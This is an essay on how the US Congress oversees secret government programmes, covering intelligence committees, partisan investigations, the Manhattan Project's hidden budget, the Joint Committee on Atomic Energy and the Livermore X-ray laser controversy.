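Members also lack expertise. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 had worked in an intelligence agency, while typically a third or more of the armed services committees' members had military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. Term limits then moved members off the committees at about the time they had become useful. Between 1975 and 2008, only 5% of House Intelligence members served for ten years or more, against 32% on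 Armed Services. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, might have supplied some of the missing expertise, but for more than forty years the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department had insisted on keeping it out of the CIA.

Zegart's remaining explanation is that Congress splits control of spending between authorising committees, which examine programmes, and appropriations committees, which provide the funds. An agency that fails to persuade the intelligence committee can go to the appropriators, who have little time to look closely. In 2010 the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, or about $91 billion per staff member. Senator Kit Bond, vice-chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said the subcommittee usually got through the entire intelligence bill in "about twenty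 minutes".

In 2004 outsiders got a rare look at a dispute between congressional committees over a secret satellite. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV announced that the Intelligence Committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to cancel the programme, which he called wasteful, and that the appropriators had overruled the committee. According to the *New York Times*, the satellite's cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and it could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather.

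Zegart doubts that ending secrecy would improve oversight much. She argues that even if officials told Congress everything, members would still not know what to ask. But several of the obstacles she describes result from secrecy, which stops members from boasting about their work, keeps lobbying out of public view, and prevents most congressional staff from reading the budget. Ending secrecy would remove those obstacles, so secrecy probably matters more than she allows.

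### Party rivalry as a motive

Legislators have a much stronger reason to investigate when the findings will hurt the other party. James Madison expected members of Congress to defend Congress itself, writing in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties soon undermined this plan. Senators run for re-election as Democrats or Republicans, and they gain little from a stronger Senate if it embarrasses a president of their own party. On this view, Congress competes with the president mainly when different parties control the two, and cooperates when one party controls both.

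Douglas Kriner, in *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?*, looked for this pattern in the Iraq war. He searched congressional hearings from March 2003 to April 2008, found 389 entries that mentioned Iraq, and kept those that included some criticism of how the Bush administration was running the war. Until January 2007 Bush's fellow Republicans controlled Congress, and committees held about 50 critical hearings in almost four years. After Democrats took control, committees held 65 in fifteen months. The average number of days of critical hearings per month rose fourfold.

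Kriner then allowed for how often Congress was in session, how many American soldiers had died, and good and bad news from Iraq. In this model, a month of divided government had about twice as many critical hearings as an otherwise similar month of unified government (coefficient 0.71).

Party control changed only once in those 62 months, so anything else that changed in early 2007 could account for part of the increase. Kriner's most striking example is Walter Reed, a military hospital in Washington where wounded soldiers were living in poor conditions. Republican committees had hardly mentioned it, and Democrats investigated it within 100 days of taking over. But the *Washington Post* did not publish its exposé until February 2007, weeks after Democrats took control. Republicans might have responded to that story too, as they did in 2004 to reports that American soldiers had abused prisoners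 at Abu Ghraib.

Kriner and Eric Schickler found the same general pattern over a much longer period. They studied every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014, covering nearly 12,000 days of hearings, and describe the results in Good Authority, a political science site. Congress was consistently more willing to investigate under divided government, especially when the parties were far apart, as they were from 1898 to 1936 and have been since 1981. Between those periods, powerful Democrats often investigated Democratic presidents. Senator J. William Fulbright, for example, held hostile hearings on Lyndon Johnson's conduct of the Vietnam War.

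Other studies make the effect look less uniform. David Mayhew found major investigations about equally common under unified and divided government between 1946 and 2002. David Parker and Matthew Dull measured how often investigations occurred, how long they lasted and how many pages they produced. LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) summarises their results for 1947 to 2004, which show that under divided government, investigations became longer and more frequent in the House but not in the Senate.

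Lowande and Peck (2015) offer some of the best evidence that elections motivate legislators to watch their rivals. State legislatures chose many senators until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters. The Senate then became substantially more likely to investigate presidents of the opposing party. Much else was changing in American politics at the time, but the amendment directly changed senators' electoral incentives.

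This competition gives legislators less reason to investigate a secret agency. Both parties have voted for its budget, usually for decades, and its director doesn't run for election. A senator who exposes its failures may do the other party little or no harm. That would explain why Zegart, unlike Kriner, thinks party control makes little difference to intelligence oversight. Party rivalry gives legislators a reason to publicise failures they have heard about, but it doesn't help them discover others. The Senate auditors who found the NRO's office towers in 1994 worked for a Democratic Congress under a Democratic president, so a patrol can succeed without a partisan motive.

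### What House committees investigate

Personal attacks on the president did not dominate House oversight even in 2019 and 2020, when a Democratic House impeached President Trump, which suggests that legislators don't care only about rivals. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, recorded every House hearing in those years and every letter that committees made public. Reynolds and Gode (2021), in *Divided Government, Disruptive President*, counted 405 hearings and 1,321 letters that examined the executive branch. The official impeachment inquiry accounted for ten of the hearings and 22 of the letters. Those 22 letters, the letters about Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference, and a batch of 81 about alleged threats to the rule of law together made up less than a tenth of all oversight letters.

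The most common subject of oversight hearings in both years was trade, agriculture and economic issues, including the management of loans to small businesses and preparations for natural disasters. Another 51 hearings were about the pandemic. Reynolds and Gode compared the subjects of oversight with the problems that Americans had called most important in the previous year's Gallup polls, and found a correlation of 0.43 for 2019 and 0.32 for 2020. With only ten policy areas compared, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

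Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, extended the count to 2021 and 2022, when Democrats held both the House and the presidency.

| House oversight of the executive branch | Divided government, 2019–2020 | Unified government, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight hearings | 405 | 323 |
| Share of all House hearings | 22% | 19% |
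| Share of all committee letters | 63% | 32% |
| Share of witnesses at oversight hearings who came from federal agencies | 43% | 51% |

The fall in hearings is modest compared with Kriner's fourfold difference over Iraq, probably because most oversight concerns routine administration, on which the parties disagree less than they do about a war. Letters fell much further, though the pandemic had inflated their number in 2020. By contrast, committees heard from proportionally fewer of the officials who knew the facts during the period of divided government. The House report *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2025) gives similar evidence from 2023 and 2024, when Republicans ran the House under President Biden. The committee held 141 hearings but heard from only 115 government witnesses.

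Unified government can also turn investigators towards other opponents. Republicans took control of both Congress and the presidency in January 2025. That year Congress focused much of its oversight on political disputes and the previous administration, according to *7 Ways Congress Should Sharpen Its Oversight in 2026* (2026) by POGO, a watchdog group that wants more attention to systemic problems. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations* records that in October 2026 the House Oversight Committee wrote to two activist groups, Free DC and Harriet's Wildest Dreams, about an alleged campaign to influence juries for political reasons.

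Brookings sorted oversight by subject rather than secrecy, so its figures can't show how much of the attention to defence went to secret programmes. They also leave out investigations of private companies, so a hearing about an AI company would not count.

### Oversight outside the hearing room

Selin and Moore object to judging Congress by its hearings. The Border Patrol inquiry lasted more than two years and ended in a written report, without a hearing on the Facebook group. One former staff member told them that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics". To measure oversight outside hearings, they obtained a list of the 6,248 documents that the GAO had sent to the main oversight committee in each chamber from 1999 to the start of 2021, more than five a week. In some, the GAO concluded that an agency had done what Congress asked.

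This is good evidence against the idea that Congress conducts oversight only when a scandal or a rival gives it reason to. Counting hearings alone probably exaggerates the importance of party conflict, because hearings are the form of oversight that voters see. Selin and Moore cite research in which voters rewarded legislators of both parties for visible oversight. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) likewise write that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, and reject the old belief that committees neglect them.

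However, sending a document doesn't mean that anyone read it. The GAO sent the House committee 586 documents in 1999 and 2000 but only 153 in 2015 and 2016. Republicans controlled the House under a Democratic president in both periods, so party control doesn't explain the fall. Scholars disagree about how much difference oversight makes. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that it significantly affects what agencies do, while Selin and Moore find little evidence that reviewing agencies' work makes them more responsive to Congress.

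The GAO figures are less reassuring for secret programmes. The office left documents with sensitive information off the list it gave Selin and Moore, so the total can't show how often it examined secret work. It also had no access to the CIA for most of the period. The GAO mostly examines programmes that are already open to inspection, so Congress may know far more about farm loans than about satellites, even if it is diligent about both.

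### Public suspicion of hidden government

Many Americans are suspicious of unelected officials. In March 2018 Monmouth University pollsters asked Americans whether a group of unelected government and military officials secretly manipulates national policy. About 27% said such a group definitely exists and another 47% said it probably does. More than seven in ten supporters of each party gave one of these two answers. But the answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. A year earlier, pollsters for ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked whether there are military, intelligence and government officials who secretly try to manipulate policy, or whether this is a conspiracy theory. Only 48% thought such officials existed, and 35% called it a conspiracy theory.

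Most Americans already suspect hidden power, but democracies can still miss it because suspicion of this kind gives an investigator nowhere to start. The people who told Monmouth that hidden officials probably run the country could not have named the programme, the budget line or the building, and they cannot compel anyone to answer. By Lupia and McCubbins's tests, a poll answer is also a poor alarm, because it takes no effort to give and carries no penalty if wrong.

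Widespread suspicion may make oversight harder, because legislators who constantly hear about secret plots have more trouble recognising a true report. Suspicion can become useful once someone supplies facts. In the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal and press reports about secret surveillance, the Senate set up the Church Committee, which uncovered systematic abuses by the intelligence agencies.

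### Measurement and inference

Researchers have reasonably good data showing that House committees investigate presidents of the other party more, especially when the parties are polarised, and that the intelligence committees hold fewer hearings than most. The claim that secrecy causes the shortage of hearings is an inference, because intelligence is also more technical and more remote from voters' lives than farming or banking. The claim that rivals receive closer scrutiny than secret programmes is an inference too. Kriner counted critical hearings about one war, while Zegart counted all the hearings of certain committees, so their counts can't be compared directly. Nobody can count what Congress has missed, either, because a deep secret enters the data only after it is revealed.

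A better test would compare how many questions Congress asked about agencies before and after the government admitted they existed. The NRO fits the prediction, since senators were arguing in public about its headquarters within two years of its acknowledgement in 1992. But the Cold War had also just ended, which gave them another reason to question intelligence spending.

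## How was the atomic bomb built with so little scrutiny from Congress?

Congress appropriated about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but very few members knew what the money was for. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people. Americans learned of it when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. By then it was comparable in size to the car industry, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Declassified records now make it possible to compare what members of Congress asked with what officials were hiding.

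### From $6,000 to $2 billion

The first payment was $6,000, which the Army and Navy transferred in February 1940 to buy materials for uranium research, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released a few days after Hiroshima. The committee in charge belonged to the Bureau of Standards, a federal physics laboratory. Pry (2010) explains in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* that the committee's needs were small enough to go unnoticed in the bureau's ordinary budget.

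On 9 October 1941 President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, to find out what a bomb would cost. Roosevelt also indicated that he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). A group of five then took charge of broad policy, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information: Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. None of them was a member of Congress. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over building the factories, because it knew how to build them and, as a military organisation, could keep them secret.

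At the end of that year Bush told Roosevelt that making a bomb would cost $400 million, of which he still needed $315 million. He warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and wanted Roosevelt to ask Congress instead for money the president could spend at his own discretion. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, finds from Bush's correspondence that he feared Congress would leak and that no appropriations committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction.

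Only the first of these reasons has much to do with Germany. The second is a reason to hide a project from people who might refuse to fund it, but part of an appropriations committee's job is to refuse to fund expensive, risky projects. The committee would also have been right to doubt the estimate, since the final cost was about five times as high.

Until 1944 the War Department paid for the project with money it already had, mostly from two accounts, one for the Army's engineers and one called "Expediting Production". By then the project was spending too fast for existing funds to cover, and General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran it, had to ask for more. Groves later wrote that the War Department hid these requests inside others.

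### What seven members of Congress knew

Hiding such large requests required help from inside Congress. In early 1944 Stimson, Marshall and Bush met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. Stimson outlined the spending so far, the expected cost, the building programme and a rough completion date. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Bush described the science and the weapon's likely power. By Groves's account, which Pry quotes, the three congressmen approved without reservation and said that the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation.

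Four senators also learned the secret, bringing the total to seven of the 531 members of Congress. The four were majority leader Alben Barkley, minority leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee for military spending.

They agreed that the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the bill it would put the money. Rayburn would inform McCormack and Martin, and the three would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had looked into these items and that nobody should question them. Other members would hear only the most general reasons.

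The military spending bill of 1944 hid $800 million for the bomb under "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes going through the record of the bill. Members had discussed the training of cadets and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff, but she found no one in either chamber who asked about that line. Most of Congress therefore lacked the first requirement for oversight, which is knowing that there is something to ask about.

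The seven leaders knew about the project and could have refused the money, but they were poorly placed to judge what they heard. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never come across the word "fission" before the meeting, and Rayburn had never heard of Bush. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with an instruction not to tell even his staff where he was going. None of them could ask an independent physicist whether the plan made sense or an engineer whether the price was reasonable.

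In a 1949 book, Bush defended the arrangement by arguing that a small-town lawyer can oversee the military because politicians succeed by knowing whom to trust. On his account, Congress put billions into the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. This is a fair description of what happened, and Stimson seems to have deserved the trust. But Bush's argument replaces the third requirement, competence to judge the answers, with confidence in the person giving them. Pry calls it a myth that Congress played no role in the project, and he is right that it could not have gone ahead without these seven. They consented and kept colleagues quiet, but they examined very little.

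### Truman, Engel and the restless Congress of 1945

A few members of Congress outside this circle noticed that something was missing. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee, which looked for waste in the war effort, began asking about a large plant that the project was building near Pasco, Washington, to make plutonium. On 17 June Stimson told Truman by telephone that the plant was part of a very important secret development, and Truman dropped the matter.

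In that conversation, Truman mainly lacked a motive to press further. He knew there was something to ask about, and his committee could summon witnesses, but he trusted Stimson, and a senator could expect little thanks for exposing a secret weapon in the middle of a war. At another point the committee decided to visit Pasco, and the War Department refused to allow it. This time the committee had a motive but didn't force the department to give way. Truman did not receive a full briefing until Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945.

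Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was more persistent. He sat on the House subcommittee that handled the Army's funding, and he toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste. He became suspicious of the project's plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the Army would not let him in or say why. In early 1944 he insisted on visiting at once, but Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, talked him out of it.

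A year later Engel tried again, and Patterson described the dispute to Stimson on 25 February 1945 in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Two weeks earlier, Patterson had asked another House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". He said the project had spent $1.2 billion, declined to answer several other questions, and met no opposition. But Engel was very angry that the department refused to give him any details. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met him and two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson said that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that it was the department's most important one and had highly qualified people behind it. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what public money was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless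 he learned more.

Engel had the knowledge and motive to press for an answer, but as a single member of the minority party he could not compel one. He did have leverage, because the House was about to debate the subcommittee's report and a speech on the floor could have exposed the project. Patterson therefore suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would "satisfy him for the time being". A congressman could judge those costs for himself, but he could not have learned from them whether the factories were worth building.

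In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves recalled what was probably the same dispute. He said that he and Stimson spent most of an afternoon wording a letter to Engel. Engel and a few colleagues finally visited Oak Ridge after Roosevelt's death. Groves claimed they were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought and warns against taking all of Groves's stories at face value.

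Patterson also told Stimson about "a growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Constituents had been passing on rumours of great waste and expensive housing on the project to their members. These complaints were fire alarms of the kind that McCubbins and Schwartz describe, and the project had well over 100,000 people on its payroll who could raise them. But Groves had compartmentalised the work, so most workers knew only their own tasks and could complain only about what they saw.

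Patterson's remedy was to send two senators and two congressmen to the main sites "for a general view". The leaders who already knew about the project would choose them. He wanted people of outstanding discretion but didn't mention expertise.

### Was the secrecy justified?

The project leaked often. Its security staff handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, which is based on the project's declassified official history. Most seem to have been accidental. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The staff also handled about 100 suspected cases of espionage.

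Anyone managing this would have dreaded a congressional hearing. Legislators also talked. Wellerstein notes that Truman worked out roughly what the Pasco plant was for and told a constituent. Rayburn told a historian that he once saw one of the seven briefed members speaking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn told the reporter privately that a good American would not print the story, and the reporter didn't.

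In 1942 the case for secrecy was strong. Vannevar Bush and his colleagues thought Germany might be ahead, and a public debate would have told German scientists that the Americans believed a bomb was possible and were spending heavily on it. The official history also mentions the value of surprise. Neither Germany nor Japan found out.

Spies inside the project told the Soviet Union about the bomb, and by 1945 Stalin's government knew far more about it than almost any member of Congress. Congressional oversight had not caused that leak. By the end of 1944, Allied scientists had also concluded from captured papers that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet officials still refused to answer Engel's questions in 1945.

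Secrecy can explain why Congress held no public hearings, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving the seven leaders without expert help. One scientist with a security clearance could have advised them, working for Rayburn rather than Groves, and only one more person would have known the secret.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members. The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee's history, relying heavily on a 1961 study by Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal. Green and Rosenthal thought the informal wartime arrangement might have been the model for the committee, because it had shown that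 a few members of Congress could approve secret spending without revealing the secret.

The committee's powers addressed the weaknesses in Congress's oversight in 1944. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members did not have to guess what to ask. From 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty on atomic energy matters, and every other agency had to supply any information on the subject that the committee requested. The committee employed about 20 staff when the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks. Members could serve for as long as they liked without giving up other committee assignments, so they had time to learn the subject, unlike the intelligence committee members whom Zegart studied.

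The joint committee could also act on what it learned. It received all bills on atomic energy and could send them to the floor, a power no other permanent joint committee has had in modern times. If the House and Senate passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise. From 1951, certain decisions, such as sharing atomic secrets with another country, had to wait before the committee for 30 days, giving it a chance to block them. Its senators held hearings on nominees to the commission. They questioned John McCone closely before he became the commission's chairman in 1958, and he later sided with the committee even against President Eisenhower's budget policy.

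All four requirements appeared to be in place, but the committee's members wanted more nuclear technology, as did the agency they were watching, and they used their powers to get it. One scholar credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it. The weapons laboratories also took part in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Green and Rosenthal thought the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy if Congress had used ordinary committees.

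In the mid-1950s Senator Clinton Anderson fought with Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, who withheld information, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser. Most of the time, however, the committee and the commission settled policy between themselves. Craig Hosmer, a Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which of the two was supposed to decide what.

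The Joint Committee had ended the executive's monopoly on atomic secrets, but it kept those secrets from the rest of Congress, much as Rayburn's group had. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He joined the Joint Committee in 1971 partly to find out, and was shocked by how close it was to the people it oversaw. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear-powered ships cost billions of dollars.

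This arrangement became harder to defend as civilian nuclear power grew. After 1954 the commission had to both promote commercial reactors and regulate their safety, which gave it a reason to play down faults that might deter customers. A sceptical committee could have corrected for that, but this one wanted the reactors built at least as much as the commission did. When safety groups criticised the commission's conflict of interest, their criticism also applied to the committee.

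In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, and a separate agency for energy research. Other congressional committees were already taking parts of the jurisdiction of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause portrayed the Joint Committee as a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. House Democrats stripped it of power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August.

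In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, the House and Senate intelligence committees already had the same right, in the same words, to be "fully and currently informed". The Joint Committee had got more out of that right, partly because few other members of Congress cared about atomic energy and the executive seldom resisted. Its success seems to have depended on those conditions, its forceful members and the statute. The Supreme Court has since ruled out one of the committee's main tools, the power to block executive decisions without passing a law.

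### Dahl on rule by experts

The Joint Committee made a few legislators into experts. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who had challenged Mills to prove that a power elite governed, doubted that expertise was what decisions about the bomb needed most. As early as 1953, he wrote in an essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions affecting more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian leader had probably ever touched. He did not think ending secrecy would solve the problem, because the choices themselves seemed to "defy wide popular understanding and control".

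Three decades later Dahl returned to the subject in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, Dahl (1985) sets out the case for what he calls guardianship, rule by a small group of unusually able people. The idea goes back to Plato. Guardians would need to know how to achieve the public good and have the virtue to pursue it. Dahl concedes that nuclear weapons are probably the best argument for such rule, since few subjects are as complicated and none could affect so many people.

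His objection is that the hardest nuclear decisions are moral ones. He lists five:

- whether nuclear war could ever be justified
- whether it is permissible to threaten it in order to prevent it
- in what circumstances, if any, to use the weapons
- which targets would be acceptable
- when surrender would be better than fighting on

Technical knowledge is relevant to all these questions but does not settle them. Planners can choose purely military targets, for example, but when players did so in a 1962 German war game that Dahl cites, the simulated attacks still killed between 10 and 15 million people. Whether any military gain could be worth that many deaths is a moral question. Even an expert's judgement that a risk is "acceptable" depends on how bad the expert thinks each outcome would be, and on whether it matters more to secure the best outcome or to avoid the worst. Dahl sees no reason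 to think that the few people who make nuclear policy are specially qualified to judge such things, and he suspects that their training may even dull their moral sense.

A defender of the system could reply that experts advise rather than rule, since Americans elect the president who would order a nuclear strike, just as they elected Roosevelt. Van Buuren, a critic of nuclear weapons, provides some of the best support for this reply in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025). Modern democracies delegate decisions all the time, and this is democratic as long as the public can hold the decision-makers to account. Delegating this decision is also practical, because a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, and no legislature can debate that fast. Deterrence can also depend on secrecy. If voters want to threaten retaliation but would never want to carry it out, the threat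 stops working once they say so openly. They may therefore have good reason to let their leaders keep quiet about what they would really do.

I find no mention of the moral question in this reply, but it doesn't need one because it leaves moral judgement to the people's elected representative.

The reply is weaker on accountability. Van Buuren argues that speed matters only for retaliation. American officials estimated in 1985 that if Soviet forces attacked Europe, they would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is long enough to consult at least some legislators. Voters also cannot choose between a candidate who would use nuclear weapons and one who is bluffing, because both have to sound equally willing.

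Neither speed nor deterrence can excuse the lack of scrutiny from Congress during the Second World War. There was time for it, since Vannevar Bush sent Roosevelt his estimate more than two and a half years before Hiroshima, and a secret bomb could not deter anyone. The Manhattan Project was kept secret because of the race with Germany, which surrendered three months before the bomb was used, and in the hope of surprising Japan.

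## How have laboratories shaped policy or escaped checks?

As the Manhattan Project's scientists retired, the United States lost most of its independent experts on nuclear weapons. The physicist José Fulco complained in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1989) that almost all their successors had trained at the weapons laboratories and then taken jobs in the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. An official who doubted a laboratory's advice would probably have had to consult one of its former employees.

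The University of California managed two of these laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, for the Department of Energy. According to Fulco, the university appointed the directors, kept some control over scientific quality, and did little else. In 1978 a university committee recommended creating a board of overseers to review everything the laboratories did. An assistant energy secretary who had worked at a laboratory replied that people in Washington were questioning whether the university's contract could continue. Fulco took this as a threat, and the university apparently dropped the idea.

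### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Livermore was developing the X-ray laser, a space weapon powered by a nuclear explosion and intended to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Its main advocates were Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found the laboratory, and his protégé Lowell Wood. They wanted it at the centre of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan proposed in March 1983 and newspapers called "Star Wars".

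An underground test on 16 December 1983 strengthened the evidence that the X-ray laser could work, according to Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser*. Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, that the project was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the project, thought this premature. He drafted a letter explaining that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel later said that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

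In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much more powerful version. He told Nitze that one device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles came within its view. Livermore had not run a nuclear test of the idea. Woodruff wrote a reply rating the chance of ever building such a weapon as "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel withheld this letter too, partly because it discussed funding with someone outside the normal budget process. A year later, when a House committee asked Batzel whether any data supported Teller's claim, he said none did.

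Woodruff could still argue his case in person. He met Keyworth briefly and Nitze for about two hours, but left Nitze nothing in writing. He never got to discuss the laser with McFarlane or with William Casey, the CIA director. Wood briefed Casey in April 1985, and his briefing included test results that the laboratory corrected that summer. Woodruff resigned as associate director in October, and in December another test showed that the beam was dimmer than the laboratory had thought.

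### What the critics could not say

Classification restricted Teller's critics more than it restricted Teller. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*, a columnist recalls meeting him at San Jose airport in April 1985. Teller was eager to talk about a secret test two weeks earlier and implied that it had succeeded, although the columnist had almost no security clearance. The columnist later learned that the claim rested on false results. Publicly correcting such a claim would have required a scientist to reveal classified data, which was a crime.

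Woodruff complained to the university in April 1987 about Teller's claims and his own treatment after he resigned. When a group opposed to Star Wars released his letter that October, he would not describe the disputed information, telling a reporter "You will never know" because it was "legitimately classified", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987).

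Congress's auditors at the GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, could see the secret data but couldn't make their reasoning public. A newspaper had reported a design flaw in the instruments that measured the laser. In GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), the auditors agreed with the Energy Department that there was no such flaw, but said they could not explain why in an unclassified document. They had found uncertain measurements, and the laboratory had rearranged some equipment as a result. The size of the programme's budget was also secret. The auditors also interviewed the critics whom the newspaper had named, who had all taken part in the programme or reviewed its work and generally supported it.

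### What the GAO found in 1988

Representative George Brown, a California Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, asked the GAO to examine Woodruff's charges. The GAO compared what Teller and Wood had told officials with what the laboratory's managers, including Woodruff, had said through official channels. Its report, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), found that the managers had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff objected to. Woodruff himself had told Keyworth in January 1984 that two of three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Teller had called all three "essentially" in quantitative agreement, and Woodruff had drafted a letter to correct him.

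Laboratory plans had also forecast the first version of the laser on roughly Teller's timetable, but they assumed funding that never arrived. The scientists the auditors interviewed disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate.

These findings count against the simple story that two enthusiasts misled the government while honest managers had to keep quiet. But the GAO accepted the official statements as its standard of comparison "without additional verification", and did not determine whether either side was correct. If the whole laboratory had been too optimistic, the auditors would not have detected it this way. They also didn't search the official records for anything like Teller's claim about the desk-sized device, the most extravagant of all the claims.

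Other investigators had closer ties to the laboratories. The Energy Department sent a former director of Livermore and the president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. The university assigned its inquiry to James Kane, a former laboratory employee, who called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". These inquiries may have been fair, but none offered Congress an outsider's opinion of the physics.

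Energy Secretary John Herrington wanted even less outside involvement. He said scientists should settle such disputes "inside the lab" and that he backed Teller, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff replied that he did not want to damage the laboratory but put his country and his principles first.

Five of the eight scientists interviewed for the GAO's report later said it had misrepresented them, according to *UC Berkeley* (Hardman, 2016), a history that strongly favours the laboratory's critics. The GAO refused to retract the report. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, it replied that some scientists might have changed their minds, but that it had checked its account of what they said at the time. In 1989 a House subcommittee under John Dingell began its own investigation. The Scientist reported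 that the subcommittee's staff accused the university's lawyers of harassing witnesses and interfering with interviews, and that the university denied this in a 36-page reply.

### How far did Teller shape policy?

Teller had less influence on the White House than his access to it suggests. On 11 June 1985, hours before Teller was due to see Reagan, Keyworth warned the president's chief of staff what to expect. In Keyworth (1985), *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, he called Wood's claims "rather startling" and the weapon's feasibility uncertain. He also explained that the administration had avoided publicizing the laser because it was nuclear and would be most useful in a surprise attack. Reagan funded research but resisted putting a new generation of nuclear weapons in space. Nitze, McFarlane and others later told the Energy Department's investigator that nobody had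 misled them, though few officials would willingly admit to having been misled.

The White House had a competent sceptic in Keyworth, but he could judge Teller's claims partly because he too came from a weapons laboratory, having run the physics division at Los Alamos. The best evidence that outsiders could judge such claims is a study that the American Physical Society released in April 1987. After 18 months, its panel concluded that laser and particle-beam defences needed performance far beyond existing technology, and expected at least a decade of research just to learn whether they were feasible. The only technical challenge came from Wood and a scientist at Los Alamos, according to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*. But the study appeared more than three years after Teller's letter to Keyworth, and by then Congress had voted on several budgets.

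The episode may also have affected arms control. Before Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, Woodruff warned a senior university official that the White House was getting biased information about missile defence. The official did not pass the warning on, as the journalist Deborah Blum recounts in the American Physical Society's newsletter. The summit collapsed over missile defence, but Reagan was attached to the whole programme, and a more cautious account of one laser probably would not have changed his position. Underground tests of X-ray lasers continued until 1992, and the United States never built the weapon.

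### A weapons programme with a civilian name

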